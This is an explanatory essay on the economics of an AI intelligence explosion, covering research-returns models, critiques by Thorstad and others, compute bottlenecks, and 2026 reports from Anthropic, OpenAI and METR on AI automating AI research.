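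He is right about the dates, and his case gets stronger if one counts animals instead of years, since early hominids were few and bred slowly. But nobody has a scale for comparing the two gains. The human lineage is also a biased sample, because we picked it for having produced us, and many other animals have had brains for just as long without anything similar happening. Selection for intelligence may also have become stronger once hominids had to compete with clever rivals, whereas Yudkowsky assumed it was constant.

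Yudkowsky also thought that in technology, roughly constant inputs had produced growing outputs. Bloom and colleagues' data contradict this, because research effort rose 18-fold for chips and 23-fold for the American economy. Yudkowsky added that nobody had built a realistic model that included feedback from AI to AI research and didn't predict an explosion. Economists have since built several models with this feedback, and whether they predict an explosion depends mainly on the returns parameter r.

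His comparison with a nuclear reactor shows why a small change in one number can matter so much. If each neutron produces 1.0006 new ones on average, the number of neutrons grows about 400-fold over 10,000 generations. If each produces 0.9994, only 0.25% of them remain. But improvements to software may well become harder to find as they accumulate, which doesn't happen with neutrons in the reactor.

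### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that a "complexity brake" slows research on natural systems, because scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories as they go deeper. They were answering the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to surpass human abilities by the middle of the century. *Existential risk from AI* reproduces an extract in which they say his timeline would require "a massive acceleration of our scientific progress" in understanding the brain.

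Kurzweil replied that the brain can't be as complicated as it looks, because its design has to fit into the genome. He estimated that the genome holds about 50 million bytes of design information after compression, and that roughly half of it concerns the brain. That is less than many computer programs contain. He argued that the brain repeats a small number of patterns many times.

The length of a design is a poor guide to how hard it is to understand. The rules of chess fit on a page, but programmers needed four decades to write a program that could beat the world champion. But Allen and Greaves based their argument on AI having to wait for neuroscience, and researchers have since built language models without understanding every facet of the brain, or even most facets of the models. These models partly support Kurzweil, since their design is compact and most of their complexity comes from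 training.

A more general complexity brake could still apply to AI research. The Interconnects newsletter essay *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, because adding agents and computing power also adds loss and repetition. In the formula for research returns, repetition lowers λ and rising complexity raises β.

### When the loop speeds up

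Suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed number of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort R is then proportional to the level of the technology A, and the formula becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if r is above 1 (that is, if λ is greater than β), stays constant if r is exactly 1, and slows if r is below 1. The table shows how many months each doubling of efficiency would take if the first took six months and crowding did not matter (λ = 1).

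| Doubling | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 12 | 6 | 4.2 |
| Third | 24 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Fourth | 48 | 6 | 2.1 |
| Fifth | 96 | 6 | 1.5 |
| All five | 186 | 30 | 17 |

Returns diminish in every column. Each doubling takes four times as much research as the last when r is 0.5, twice as much when r is 1, and 1.4 times as much when r is 2. But each doubling also doubles the number of researchers. When r is 2, the number of researchers grows faster than the amount of research needed, so each doubling takes about 30 percent less time than the last. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion unless they are getting harder fast enough to offset the growth in researchers.

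Crowding makes progress speed up or slow down more gradually. If λ is one half and r is still 2, each doubling takes about 16 percent less time than the one before, instead of 30 percent less.

If the column for r = 2 continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into the first 20.5 months. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains why this is unlikely even as an approximation. Each generation of AI takes time to build before it can work on the next. Unless that build time shrinks towards zero, growth may be faster than exponential but can't reach infinity on a fixed date. This faster growth would probably end when developers could no longer shorten the build time. The paper also notes that such a model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. The model may understate what could happen, because the AIs doing the research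 could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

A feedback loop that fades may still produce a great deal of progress first. Suppose r is 0.5, but automation makes research ten times as fast at the start. If doublings used to take six months each, the first four now take nine months instead of two years, and the fifth takes longer than six months. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a more detailed model with a feedback strength of 0.7, in which the first year after full automation still brings 3.5 years' worth of progress without additional chips. A government preparing for rapid change would have to take such a burst almost as seriously as a runaway loop.

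### The burden of proof

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but denies that anyone has given good reason to expect the long acceleration that an intelligence explosion would need. Ordinary exponential growth is too slow, since an intelligence growing by 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. The usual models instead assume hyperbolic growth. In one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

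Thorstad considers such growth so unusual that only very strong evidence could make it credible. A short period of acceleration is not enough. In a well-known 1960 forecast, for example, researchers fitted a hyperbolic curve to past world population and found that population would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the projections Thorstad cites have population levelling off at around 11 billion.

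His main positive evidence is that ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent while the growth of crop yields fell by 15 percent, so research productivity fell by nearly half. He gives Moore's law as another example.

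Moore's law is the wrong example for his purpose. Its r is about 5, which means that each doubling of chip density took only about 15 percent more researchers than the one before. If the number of chip researchers had doubled every time density did, the industry would have accelerated sharply. Crops and the American economy are much better examples for him, because their values of r are far below 1 and a loop with such returns would fade quickly.

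Eth and Davidson argue the other side. They find that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which in their model is enough for an explosion once AI systems can do all of the research. But without their upward adjustments, r for language models is near 1 and very uncertain. That supports Thorstad's complaint about weak evidence, but it is equally a problem for anyone confident that the loop would fade.

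Thorstad's argument is strongest on duration. Defenders of the hypothesis often imagine machines a hundred or a thousand times as intelligent as people. If intelligence could be measured in doublings, that would take seven to ten of them, and r would have to stay above 1 through most of them. Estimates from past research can't show that it will, and the formula they rely on includes no upper limit.

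### Whether a fixed supply of chips would choke the loop

Automated researchers need chips both to run on and for their experiments. Eth and Davidson expect that soon after full automation, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. How much that would help depends on how well more thinking can replace more experiments.

Suppose a company multiplies its research labour by 1,000 while its computing power for experiments stays the same. If the two inputs have equal weight and can replace each other moderately well, research effort equals the square root of their product and rises about 32-fold. But if every project consists of six months of thinking followed by six months of waiting for experiments, cutting the thinking to almost no time halves the length of a project, so the extra labour only doubles output.

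These assumptions also change the threshold for r. In the square-root case, doubling AI labour raises research effort by only 41 percent, and the loop accelerates only if r is above 2. Eth and Davidson allow for fixed hardware by halving r instead of doubling the threshold, which is equivalent. When experiments are strictly necessary, as in the example of waiting, the loop eventually fades whatever the value of r.

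The threshold goes back to 1 if better software reduces the resources experiments need as fast as efficiency improves. Eth and Davidson also use such savings to answer the objection that each generation may take months to train, since more efficient training takes less time.

These savings disappear if a team has to test its ideas at the scale of its largest training run, which may be necessary for methods that help mainly in large models.

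Cunningham and colleagues describe another way a loop may accelerate and then stall. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI systems are good at improving only one of them. Making that stage ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55. A further tenfold improvement cuts it only to 50.5. They expect such "growth spurts" because AI is likely to help most with work that a computer can check with little computation. Some of that work also has limited room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as fast.

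Treating the supply of chips as fixed is partly a simplification. Better AI earns money that companies can spend on more chips, which creates a second, slower feedback loop through the economy. Cunningham and colleagues note that this loop already operates within individual companies.

### How strong the loop was in 2026

People still do part of the research, so the loop in operation today is weaker than the one in the table. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether it is nevertheless strong enough to keep accelerating progress without any growth in staff or computing power. They measure AI's abilities by the Epoch Capabilities Index and arrive at a condition that one can write as

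required gain in research effort per index point = 1 ÷ (6.5 × r)

The 6.5 comes from the slope of the index, on which doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the required gain is about 15 percent per point. Those 4.5 points then roughly double research effort, which is just enough to double efficiency again in the same time.

The estimate of the actual gain starts in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear benefit for programmers. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported getting about four times as much done with AI, and the company's models had gained 16 points. Output therefore rose by an average of about 9 percent per point, compounded, which makes the loop of AI improving AI too weak to offset falling returns.

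This conclusion is sensitive to r. If r were 2, which some published estimates allow, the required gain would fall to about 8 percent and the loop would already be strong enough. The gain per point may also have risen recently, which the average would not show. If the whole fourfold increase had come with the last eight points, the gain would be about 17 percent per point. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and people's work is only one input to research.

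They also offer another way to estimate the gain, which points to a weaker loop. Older data suggest that one index point has the same effect as 15 to 30 percent more AI labour. The effect on all research is that percentage multiplied by AI labour's share of research spending. If AI labour made up a fifth of spending, a point would add 3 to 6 percent. For a point to add 15 percent, AI labour would have to make up between half and all of research spending.

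Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Wen's *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which AI systems modify themselves. Some systems kept useful changes and, in limited settings, got better at producing further ones, but Wen finds no evidence yet that improvement reliably accelerates.

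### What the companies report

According to Anthropic's own figures, reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. AI "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area. If that 26 percent of the work now took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect may be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people have to check what it produces. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint at the company.

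Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports results on individual tasks, including a test in which a model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. This is rapid progress, but the task has a fixed goal and an automatic score, and bursts of progress are most likely in that kind of work.

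Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path and asked models to propose the next step. A Claude model acting as judge preferred the best model's proposal to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Because the test used only moments when researchers had chosen badly, the scores show that models improved, but not that Claude has better judgement than the researchers.

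Anthropic argues that a large acceleration may not require good judgement. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, researchers mostly enlarge something, see what breaks and fix it. If AI systems do this routine work, each person can direct much more of it. The argument is plausible for progress with current methods. But when those methods reach their limits, further progress may require the kind of idea that AI systems have so far rarely supplied. Anthropic includes such a stall among its scenarios but considers it unlikely.

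Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's most recent figures, from 18 November 2026. The success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks that take people two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The agents completed 79 percent of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 25 percent of those to write code for running models.

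OpenAI also asked its researchers where their ideas came from. Those who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's programming agent. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

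According to the same report, the average OpenAI researcher in October used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, or roughly $600,000 to $900,000 a year, depending on whether weekends count. That may be as much as a researcher's salary, although the agents presumably cost OpenAI less. Experiments used most of the company's research computing in 2024, so AI labour has probably not reached half of research spending. But agent labour per researcher, measured in working days, grew 11-fold from May to October. This growth adds to research effort, so if progress did not speed up in proportion, each additional agent achieved less than the earlier ones.

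The best direct evidence on the pace of progress comes from an 11-week study of Anthropic that METR published in November. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, METR found that the abilities of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty, and found no conclusive evidence of an obstacle that would slow progress in the coming year. If the 80 percent is right, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI made it about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. That is much less than the fourfold gain staff reported, but the two figures need not match, because part of the progress comes from larger training runs.

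Outsiders can't check the attribution. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the study shortly before its stock market launch and redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful.

Even an accurate figure of 1.9 would not show that the loop can sustain itself. A loop below the threshold can also speed up research when AI tools improve, as long as companies keep adding staff and chips. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but Anthropic's other resources were not held fixed during the study, so it is unknown whether the pace would have kept rising if they had been.
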